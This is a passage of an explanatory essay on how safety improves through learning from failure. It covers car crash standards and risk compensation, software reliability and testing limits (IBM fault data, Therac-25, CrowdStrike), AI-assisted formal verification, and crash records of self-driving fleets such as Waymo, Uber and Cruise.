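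"Everything else" is what the vehicle estimate leaves unexplained, so it doesn't measure how much ambulances or drink-driving laws achieved. Alcohol-related deaths fell by 39% between 1982 and 1997, according to the CDC, which lists tougher laws, a higher drinking age and lower alcohol consumption among the likely reasons. Road engineers also learned from crashes and added guardrails, barriers between opposing lanes and signposts that break away when a car hits them.

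Road deaths fell much more in other countries than in the United States after 1990, with broadly similar car technology. In 1990, Britain and the United States both had about two deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By 2019 the rate was about 0.5 in Britain and 1.11 in the United States. Over the same period, annual deaths fell 71% in Sweden, from 772 to 221, and 18% in the United States. In 1997 Sweden adopted a policy of designing roads on the assumption that drivers make mistakes. It built roundabouts and put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on crashes.

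Drivers' habits also explain some of the gap. Americans were less likely than people in most comparable countries to wear seat belts in the front seat, and about a third of US road deaths involved drunk driving, according to beSpacific's *CDC Report*.

American road deaths also rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021, although people drove less. Cars could not have become that much more dangerous in two years. Changes in how people drove during the pandemic, including more speeding, explain the rise much better.

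### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new safety standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman used trends from before the 1966 laws to predict later deaths, and found that about as many people had died as predicted. He argued that protected drivers took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit and endangered pedestrians. Researchers call this response to safety measures *risk compensation*.

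Peltzman was right to doubt the 20% figure, but his data ended in 1972, when many cars on the road had been built before the standards. Kahane later estimated that deaths inside cars and light trucks that year would have been only about 5% higher without the devices. A forecast from earlier trends could easily miss such a small effect.

Risk compensation could still make Kahane's total too high. Many of the evaluations measured how likely people were to die once they had crashed. If belts led drivers to take more risks and crash more often, that method would count the survivors of those extra crashes as lives saved.

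The best later evidence suggests that this effect is small for seat belts. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states that introduced belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved lives inside cars, though fewer than NHTSA had estimated, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside them. Pedestrian deaths per person also fell by 41% between 1975 and 1997, while cars were becoming much safer for their occupants. People may have been walking less, but the fall is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that drivers cancel out the whole benefit.

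Drivers seem more likely to compensate for equipment they can feel working. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and their drivers drove more aggressively. Kahane's total leaves out antilock brakes because NHTSA had not found that they significantly reduced deaths. An energy-absorbing steering column gives drivers no reason to drive differently, since few know it is there.

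### Passing the test on one side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, introduced a crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front end, as it might hit a tree or a pole. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened the cars' structures.

In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for protecting the driver. Only one protected the passenger equally well. Some manufacturers had visibly reinforced only the side that the institute had been testing. The institute began rating the passenger side the following year, and manufacturers improved that side too.

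Starting with the driver's side made some sense, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. The improvements seem to have helped in real crashes. The institute found that drivers of vehicles with the top rating in the original test were about 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of those with the lowest. But a high score was good evidence only for the seat and the kind of crash tested. The test that early air bags passed had the same weakness, because it was designed around a grown man.

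### People outside the car

American pedestrian deaths rose over 80%, from 4,109 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025 even as total road deaths fell, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026).

Belts, air bags and stronger doors don't protect people the car hits. Of the 613,501 people saved in Kahane's estimate, only 2,936, or about one in 200, were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Better brakes and stability control saved them by helping drivers avoid a collision.

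Researchers have not fully explained the rise in American pedestrian deaths. Most of the increase happened after dark, and many of the deaths occurred on wide, fast city roads with few safe crossings. Phones may distract drivers, but they are also common in Europe, where pedestrian deaths mostly fell. Americans have also switched from cars to SUVs and pickups, whose tall fronts tend to strike a person's chest or head. In 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than those with low, sloping fronts.

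Since the 2000s, Europe and Japan have had rules that limit how badly the front of a car may injure a pedestrian. NHTSA did not propose a comparable American standard until September 2024, fifteen years after pedestrian deaths began to rise.

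## Does software become safe by finding and fixing faults?

A software company can write a repair in an afternoon and send it to millions of computers overnight, whereas car manufacturers took about seven years after the first air-bag death to redesign the bags. Repeated repair makes most software much more reliable, but it removes the rarest faults very slowly. Testing also can't show in advance that a program is reliable enough to fly an airliner, so aviation engineers need other safeguards.

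### How software differs from metal

Unlike rust or cracks in a metal part, software faults are there from the start, as Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The same input in the same conditions triggers the same fault every time. But nobody knows when a user will next supply that input, so failures arrive unpredictably, and engineers can still measure their rate.

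All copies of a program are identical, so one repair can fix them all. They also share every undiscovered fault, so a spare copy offers little protection against those faults. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried two computers to track its motion, both running software from the older Ariane 4. On the first flight, in June 1996, a number grew too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it. Both computers shut down within a fraction of a second, and the rocket blew up about 40 seconds after launch.

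Small changes to software can also have enormous effects. A bridge girder that is 1% too thin is slightly weak, but a program with one wrong character may work for years and then do something disastrous. Engineers therefore can't give software a safety margin by making it stronger than it needs to be. Testing a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure shows that it can withstand normal use, but a program that handles a difficult input can still fail on an easy one.

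### Common faults go first

*Reliability growth* is the improvement that comes from repeatedly testing a program and repairing the faults that appear. Suppose a program has three faults. On average, the first causes a failure every 10 hours, the second every 1,000 hours and the third every 100,000 hours. Testers will probably find the first within a day or two, and repairing it cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. They will need weeks to find the second and, with a single computer, about 11 years to find the third.

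If a fault has a failure rate of λ, the chance that it has not appeared after *t* hours of testing is e^(−λt). If every repair works, the program's expected failure rate after *t* hours is the sum over all its original faults:

expected failure rate = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + λ₃e^(−λ₃t) + …

In the example, 100 hours of testing would lower the expected failure rate from about one in 10 hours to one in 1,100 hours. Almost all the remaining risk would come from the 1,000-hour fault.

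Real programs follow a similar pattern. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) analysed a command-and-control system that engineers had repaired after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, it could run for an average of 289 seconds before failing again. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the average had risen to 1,054 seconds. About 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) reports that engineers at Siemens saw a similar decline, with each successive fault's failure rate roughly a fixed fraction of the one before.

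### IBM's 5,000-year faults

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in nine large software products. He grouped the faults by how long one installation would run, on average, before each fault caused a failure. The table shows the figures for one product, as reproduced by Littlewood. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of failures each group would cause if nobody fixed any faults.

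| Average running time before the fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About 2% of the faults, those that cause failures most often, account for two-thirds of the failures. A third of the faults cause failures so rarely that repairing all of them would prevent less than 1% of failures.

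A late repair can make a program worse, because programmers sometimes add a new fault while removing an old one. Suppose one repair in 100 adds a fault that causes a failure every five years. On average, each repair then adds 0.002 failures a year, ten times as many as it prevents by removing a fault that causes one every 5,000 years. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from fixing a few frequent faults that users found early. For most of the faults they found later, a typical customer would do better to install the repair only after running into the problem.

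IBM knew about such rare faults because many customers ran the same software. If 10,000 computers run a program, a fault that each would hit once in 5,000 years will appear somewhere about twice a year. A widely used program can therefore become more reliable than any test laboratory could make it, if its users can tolerate the failures along the way.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that a program runs for *t* hours without failing. If its failure rate is a constant λ, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λt). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that would make this chance only 5%:

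e^(−λt) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

After 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the program fails fewer than three times per 1,000 hours on average. The most critical flight-control software is required to fail no more than about once per billion hours. To demonstrate this with the same confidence, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, but its inputs would still have to match those of real flights.

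Repairing the program makes this problem worse, because the repair might introduce a new fault and earlier tests can't rule that out. Littlewood says the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the last change.

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record says about the future. If the testers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *s* hours is:

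t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Littlewood and Strigini were describing what engineers can know before they put a program into service. Some programs have proved extremely reliable, but people learned this only after using them for a very long time.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They considered whether engineers could save time by measuring how fast a program improved as faults were fixed and projecting the trend forward. They applied this method to six experimental programs, with a target of one failure in 10 billion hours. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to wait 45,000 to 680,000 years for the last fault they needed to remove.

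They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version gives a wrong answer to one input in a million, and the errors are independent, at least two versions will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion:

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

Separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood writes that separate versions do help, but that nobody knows by how much in a particular case.

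Testing can support more modest claims. To show with 99% confidence that a nuclear reactor's shutdown system fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, engineers need about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Engineers ran such a test on the software at Britain's Sizewell B power station. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should measure reliability wherever they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

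### What aviation relies on instead

DO-178, the main standard for airliner software, governs how manufacturers write and check programs but sets no numerical failure rate for them. Its 1992 edition said that the methods then available for estimating such a rate could not be trusted enough. Manufacturers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to tests of that code. If a fault could cause a catastrophe, the tests must also show that every condition in every decision can change the result. For example, if a program lowers the flaps when the speed is low and the pilot has moved a lever, testers must show that the speed and the lever can each change whether the flaps lower.

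Littlewood objects that nobody has shown that these practices are enough to limit failures to one in a billion hours. Even so, airliners have a good record with software. Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and verified life-critical software. Airlines have since adopted far more software, yet flying has become much safer. This safety record doesn't show how reliable the software is, but it does show that the warning was too pessimistic about airliners.

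Another precaution is to keep critical programs simple and add complexity slowly, as Leveson suggests in an IEEE PSES newsletter essay comparing software with steam boilers. The essay contrasts two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could analyse with mathematical methods as well as tests. Sizewell B's had 100,000 lines, too many for the most thorough methods of the time.

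The essay also compares voting programs with the fusible plugs that failed to prevent boiler explosions. Engineers adopted both before they understood the failures they were trying to prevent. Voting had worked for computer hardware because parts wear out at different times, but it does not protect against a mistake in the design.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer. It could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had *interlocks*, separate hardware that blocked the beam unless everything was in position. The manufacturer, AECL, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, much of it reused from the Therac-20.

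The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson, *The Therac-25*, 2017). At least three of them died.

AECL could not reproduce the failure that caused an overdose in Ontario in July 1985. Its engineers suspected a faulty switch that reported the position of the turntable holding the target. They changed how the machine checked the switches and told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The repair was plausible, but the overdoses continued.

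In March and April 1986, two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. Each time, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed changes made during that time. The hospital's physicist and the operator discovered this by retyping the treatment until they could reproduce the error. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry.

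A different fault caused another fatal overdose in January 1987, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a safety check whenever a counter was at zero. The counter returned to zero each time it passed 255, and the operator happened to press a button at one of those moments. AECL finally added hardware interlocks, which could protect patients even from software faults that nobody had yet found.

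AECL had been falsely confident because of the Therac-20's safe record. The earlier model contained some of the same faults, but its interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone. As with the angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX, the good service record no longer applied once engineers had changed the surrounding system. Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the designers asked the program to do the wrong thing. MCAS fits this description. She bases the claim on 30 years of studying accidents but gives no count.

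### CrowdStrike and staged release

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers that ran its software. A rule in the file needed 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. Earlier files of this kind had worked because none used the 21st value.

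CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike had normally let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it had sent data files like this one to everybody at once. After the crash, it began to use *staged release* for these files too. In a staged release, a company first sends a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had done this in July, the file would probably have crashed tens of thousands of computers instead of millions.

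Many companies combine staged release with *automatic rollback*, in which monitoring software restores the previous version if errors increase. Rollback works only while the computer can still receive instructions, and many of the crashed computers could not.

After a serious failure, many software companies also hold a *blameless review*. Staff write down what happened and what each person knew at the time, then agree on changes to the system. Managers promise not to punish honest mistakes, for the same reason that NASA removes names from pilots' reports.

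Staged release catches frequent faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 10,000 computers run a new version for a day without failing, that is 240,000 hours of use. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 80,000 hours, or about one every nine years on each computer. More than 95% of the faults in the IBM table are rarer than that.

The first users also bear the harm. That is acceptable if a shopping website shows 1% of its customers a blank page for ten minutes, because the company can restore the old version and lose little, but restoring old software does not undo a radiation overdose. Harm may also appear too slowly for a staged release to catch it. The hospital in Yakima overdosed a patient in December 1985 but did not recognise this until after it overdosed another in 1987.

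### Proving that a program works

Engineers who use *formal verification* don't have to wait for failures. They write an exact description of what a program must do, called a *specification*, and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every allowed input. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. Because the proof covers all those inputs, it can rule out faults that testers might not encounter in thousands of years.

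Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the work required. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

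In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the project produced about a billion lines of proof code.

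The proofs started from 239 existing test programs, which engineers normally run on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. It doesn't cover other ways of using the libraries or hardware that differs from the model. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an entire Linux program on one.

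A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Automated tools rarely detect such *logic bugs*, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Engineers can prove that a program has no logic bugs of a particular kind, but only if they first specify the rule it must obey. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing the right specification has become the main difficulty now that AI can do much of the proving.

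A proof like Claude's could have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, a memory error, if it had covered the program and its data files. It would have missed the Therac-25 faults, because that program could deliver an overdose without any memory error. Even if Boeing had proved that MCAS met its specification, both aircraft would still have crashed, because the specification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

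Littlewood proposes using proof where it is easiest, on a simple backup for a complicated system. Sizewell B's shutdown software has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose that the software fails once in 10,000 emergencies and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup's design contains any fault at all. If these are independent, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

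Engineers could not show by testing the whole system that it would fail only once in a million emergencies, but they might be able to justify each of the two smaller claims. The method works well for a reactor because the backup has one simple job, shutting the reactor down. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple way to become safe.

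## How do self-driving fleets learn from disengagements and rare events?

Self-driving cars are the closest of these precedents to today's AI models, because their software consists partly of neural networks that engineers train on recorded driving. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, engineers can't find the faulty line and correct it. They have to train the network on more cyclists, then check that it has not become worse at something else. This makes the software harder to repair than ordinary software, but a self-driving car can usually pull over when something goes wrong, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

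Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla mainly sells cars whose drivers must watch the road while the software drives, but it also began a robotaxi service in 2025.

### From a strange event to a new release

The cycle starts when a car records something unusual, such as hard braking. Engineers identify the kind of event and look for similar ones in the fleet's recordings, or create them in a simulator. They retrain the network on these examples, then rerun old cases that earlier versions handled well to check that the new version still does. Finally, they release the new version to a few cars at a time.

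In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how Tesla corrected a network that detected a car and the bicycle on its rear rack as two separate objects. Engineers collected similar images from the fleet, had people label each car and its bicycle as one object, and retrained the network. In 2021 Karpathy said that Tesla had written 221 *triggers*, rules for when a car should save a recording. One trigger fired when the cameras and the radar disagreed. Tesla also ran new networks in *shadow mode*, where they processed what the car saw but did not control the car, so engineers could look for mistakes without endangering anyone.

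In December 2025, Waymo described its own process for learning from its fleet's driving. Software called the Critic searches for poor decisions. Waymo generates better responses to the same situations, trains the driving software on them and tests the retrained software in a simulator, where the Critic checks it again. Waymo releases the software only if it passes a safety review.

Simulators let engineers change a recorded event, for instance by making a pedestrian step out half a second earlier. But if the new software brakes sooner than the old software did, the driver behind would react differently than in the recording. The simulator has to predict that reaction, and a wrong prediction can hide a fault in the software or show one that isn't there.

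Tesla can collect examples from millions of customers' cars, where the drivers' actions show what a person would do in each situation. But when a driver takes over, engineers can't be sure what the software would have done next. Waymo has only a few thousand cars, but its crashes show directly how well the cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Neither company has published enough to show how much of its progress comes from failures on the road and how much from better neural networks and sensors.

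### Why disengagements are a poor measure

A *disengagement* happens when a self-driving system hands over control or a human takes it. For about a decade, California required companies that tested self-driving cars with a human on board to report their disengagements every year. Journalists often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Most disengagements are not near misses. In the first round of reports, Google's project, which later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. The driver had taken over for safety in 69 of these. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

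Companies also counted disengagements differently. Apple's report for 2018 worked out at roughly one per mile. But in July of that year, Apple began to count only "important" disengagements, and it listed 28 of those in about 56,000 miles, or one per 2,000 miles. The two rates differ mainly because Apple changed what it counted.

A company can also lower its disengagement count by testing on quiet suburban roads or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Waiting longer makes a crash more likely. Cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel have no driver to take over, so the count doesn't cover them.

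California adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. They replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the car's ability to drive. Companies had asked for this change so that they would not have to report routine handovers, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) agreed that it would show safety problems more clearly. Companies must still judge what counts as a failure. They must now also report how far their cars drive, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This may be the more useful change. Until now only Waymo has published its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate crash rates for the other fleets, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out.

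### 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove that they were as safe as people. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound used for software, a fleet would need this many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher:

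3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. If the fleet did have fatal crashes, measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

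Fleets have since grown much larger than a hundred cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 51 million in the previous three months. At that pace, it passed 275 million in the first half of July. Reaching that distance does not complete the test, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo also kept changing its software, and under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, the count would restart with each new version.

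### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

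Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
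| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The figures for human drivers come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, and exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes by nearly half, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

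*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research group. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (interval 60–75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

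Critics object mostly to the comparison with average drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called human driving far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as many old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo answers part of this objection with a study of insurance claims that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those models.

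Injuries were also lower partly because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell about as much as injuries did. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on those roads. It does not show how they would do in snow or on unfamiliar roads, or how safe any other company's cars are.

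A crash in January 2026 illustrates the dispute over the benchmark. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school.

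### Fatal crashes

We can't yet tell from the data whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

The IIHS figures show roughly how far away an answer is. In the cities Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is higher than the RAND figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

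Waymo's cars have been in at least two. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed him. Even if these were the only two, a fleet with the human rate would do as well by luck about 6% of the time:

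e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.062

Both the result and the way these crashes happened point in Waymo's favour, but one or two more fatal crashes would make the count look ordinary.

### The long tail

An *edge case* is a rare situation that a system's design or training did not cover. Each one may be extremely unlikely, but there are a great many, and together they form the *long tail* of driving.

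A fleet can estimate how much of the tail it has yet to meet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and N₁ of them are the only example of their type, then:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events, and 100 of them are one of a kind. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 100/1,000, or 10%. To see why, pick one of the 1,000 events at random and treat it as the next event. There is a 10% chance that the other 999 include nothing like it.

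If the fleet grows until it has recorded 10,000 events, 300 of them of a type seen only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type falls from 10% to 3%. But if unusual events have also risen from 20 a week to 200, the number of new types rises from two a week to six. The public could therefore see more new kinds of failure each month even though the fleet was steadily learning.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types, and it does not measure how dangerous a new type will be. It also assumes the next event comes from the same kind of driving as the earlier ones, so it fails when a company starts driving in a new city or on freeways.

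Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that there may be too many types of rare event for this kind of learning to work. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are ten equally common types of surprise, engineers will soon see and fix them all. But if there are 100,000, each appears once every 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, engineers will have fixed about 100 of them and lowered the risk by 0.1 per cent. Koopman concluded that companies can't simply drive until the surprises run out, and that their cars also need to detect unfamiliar situations and respond safely.

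This resembles IBM's 5,000-year faults, but a trained network may learn faster than the example suggests. Training on one kind of roadworks can help it handle other kinds it has never encountered, whereas a repair to an ordinary program usually fixes only one fault. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that surprises dangerous enough to hurt people are already fairly rare on the streets where it drives, though the rate can't show how many types of surprise remain.

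Cars in the same fleet can also meet the same edge case at nearly the same time. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software misjudged which way the pickup would move. Waymo updated the software and later issued its first recall. A recall of self-driving software is usually a formal notice to NHTSA about an update the company sends to the cars remotely.

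Two years later, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said its cars could cross a junction with dead lights but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. That precaution worked when one light failed, but when hundreds failed together, the requests piled up and the cars sat waiting for replies.

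### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, to limit false alarms, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

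Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, had warned executives in an email that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Uber should have learned from these incidents, but it had not acted on them in time.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly registered a side collision. The robotaxi then pulled over, as its designers intended after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

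The next day, Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash but did not tell them about the dragging. Some officials said they never saw that part. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise made a fairly simple software change so that its 950 cars would stay where they were after a crash like this one, but it could not repair its relationship with regulators as quickly. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

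Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes. The industry continued, but the two companies had little time to apply the lessons.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, NHTSA, gives a dated account of how the company learned from this failure.

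| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo finishes rolling out a new software release |
| 22 September | Monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers notice more cars passing buses and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent repair |
| 5–17 November | Waymo sends the repair to its cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |

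The fault came from an improvement to Waymo's software. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it now sometimes classified the Waymo as blocking the stopped bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. As with the sensor and MCAS on the 737 MAX, the danger came from combining two parts that were not obviously dangerous alone.

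Waymo completed the repair eight weeks after the first known case, and no car had hit anyone. But its cars kept illegally passing school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of 19 cases that school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The authorities asked Waymo to suspend service near schools. Waymo refused, saying its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

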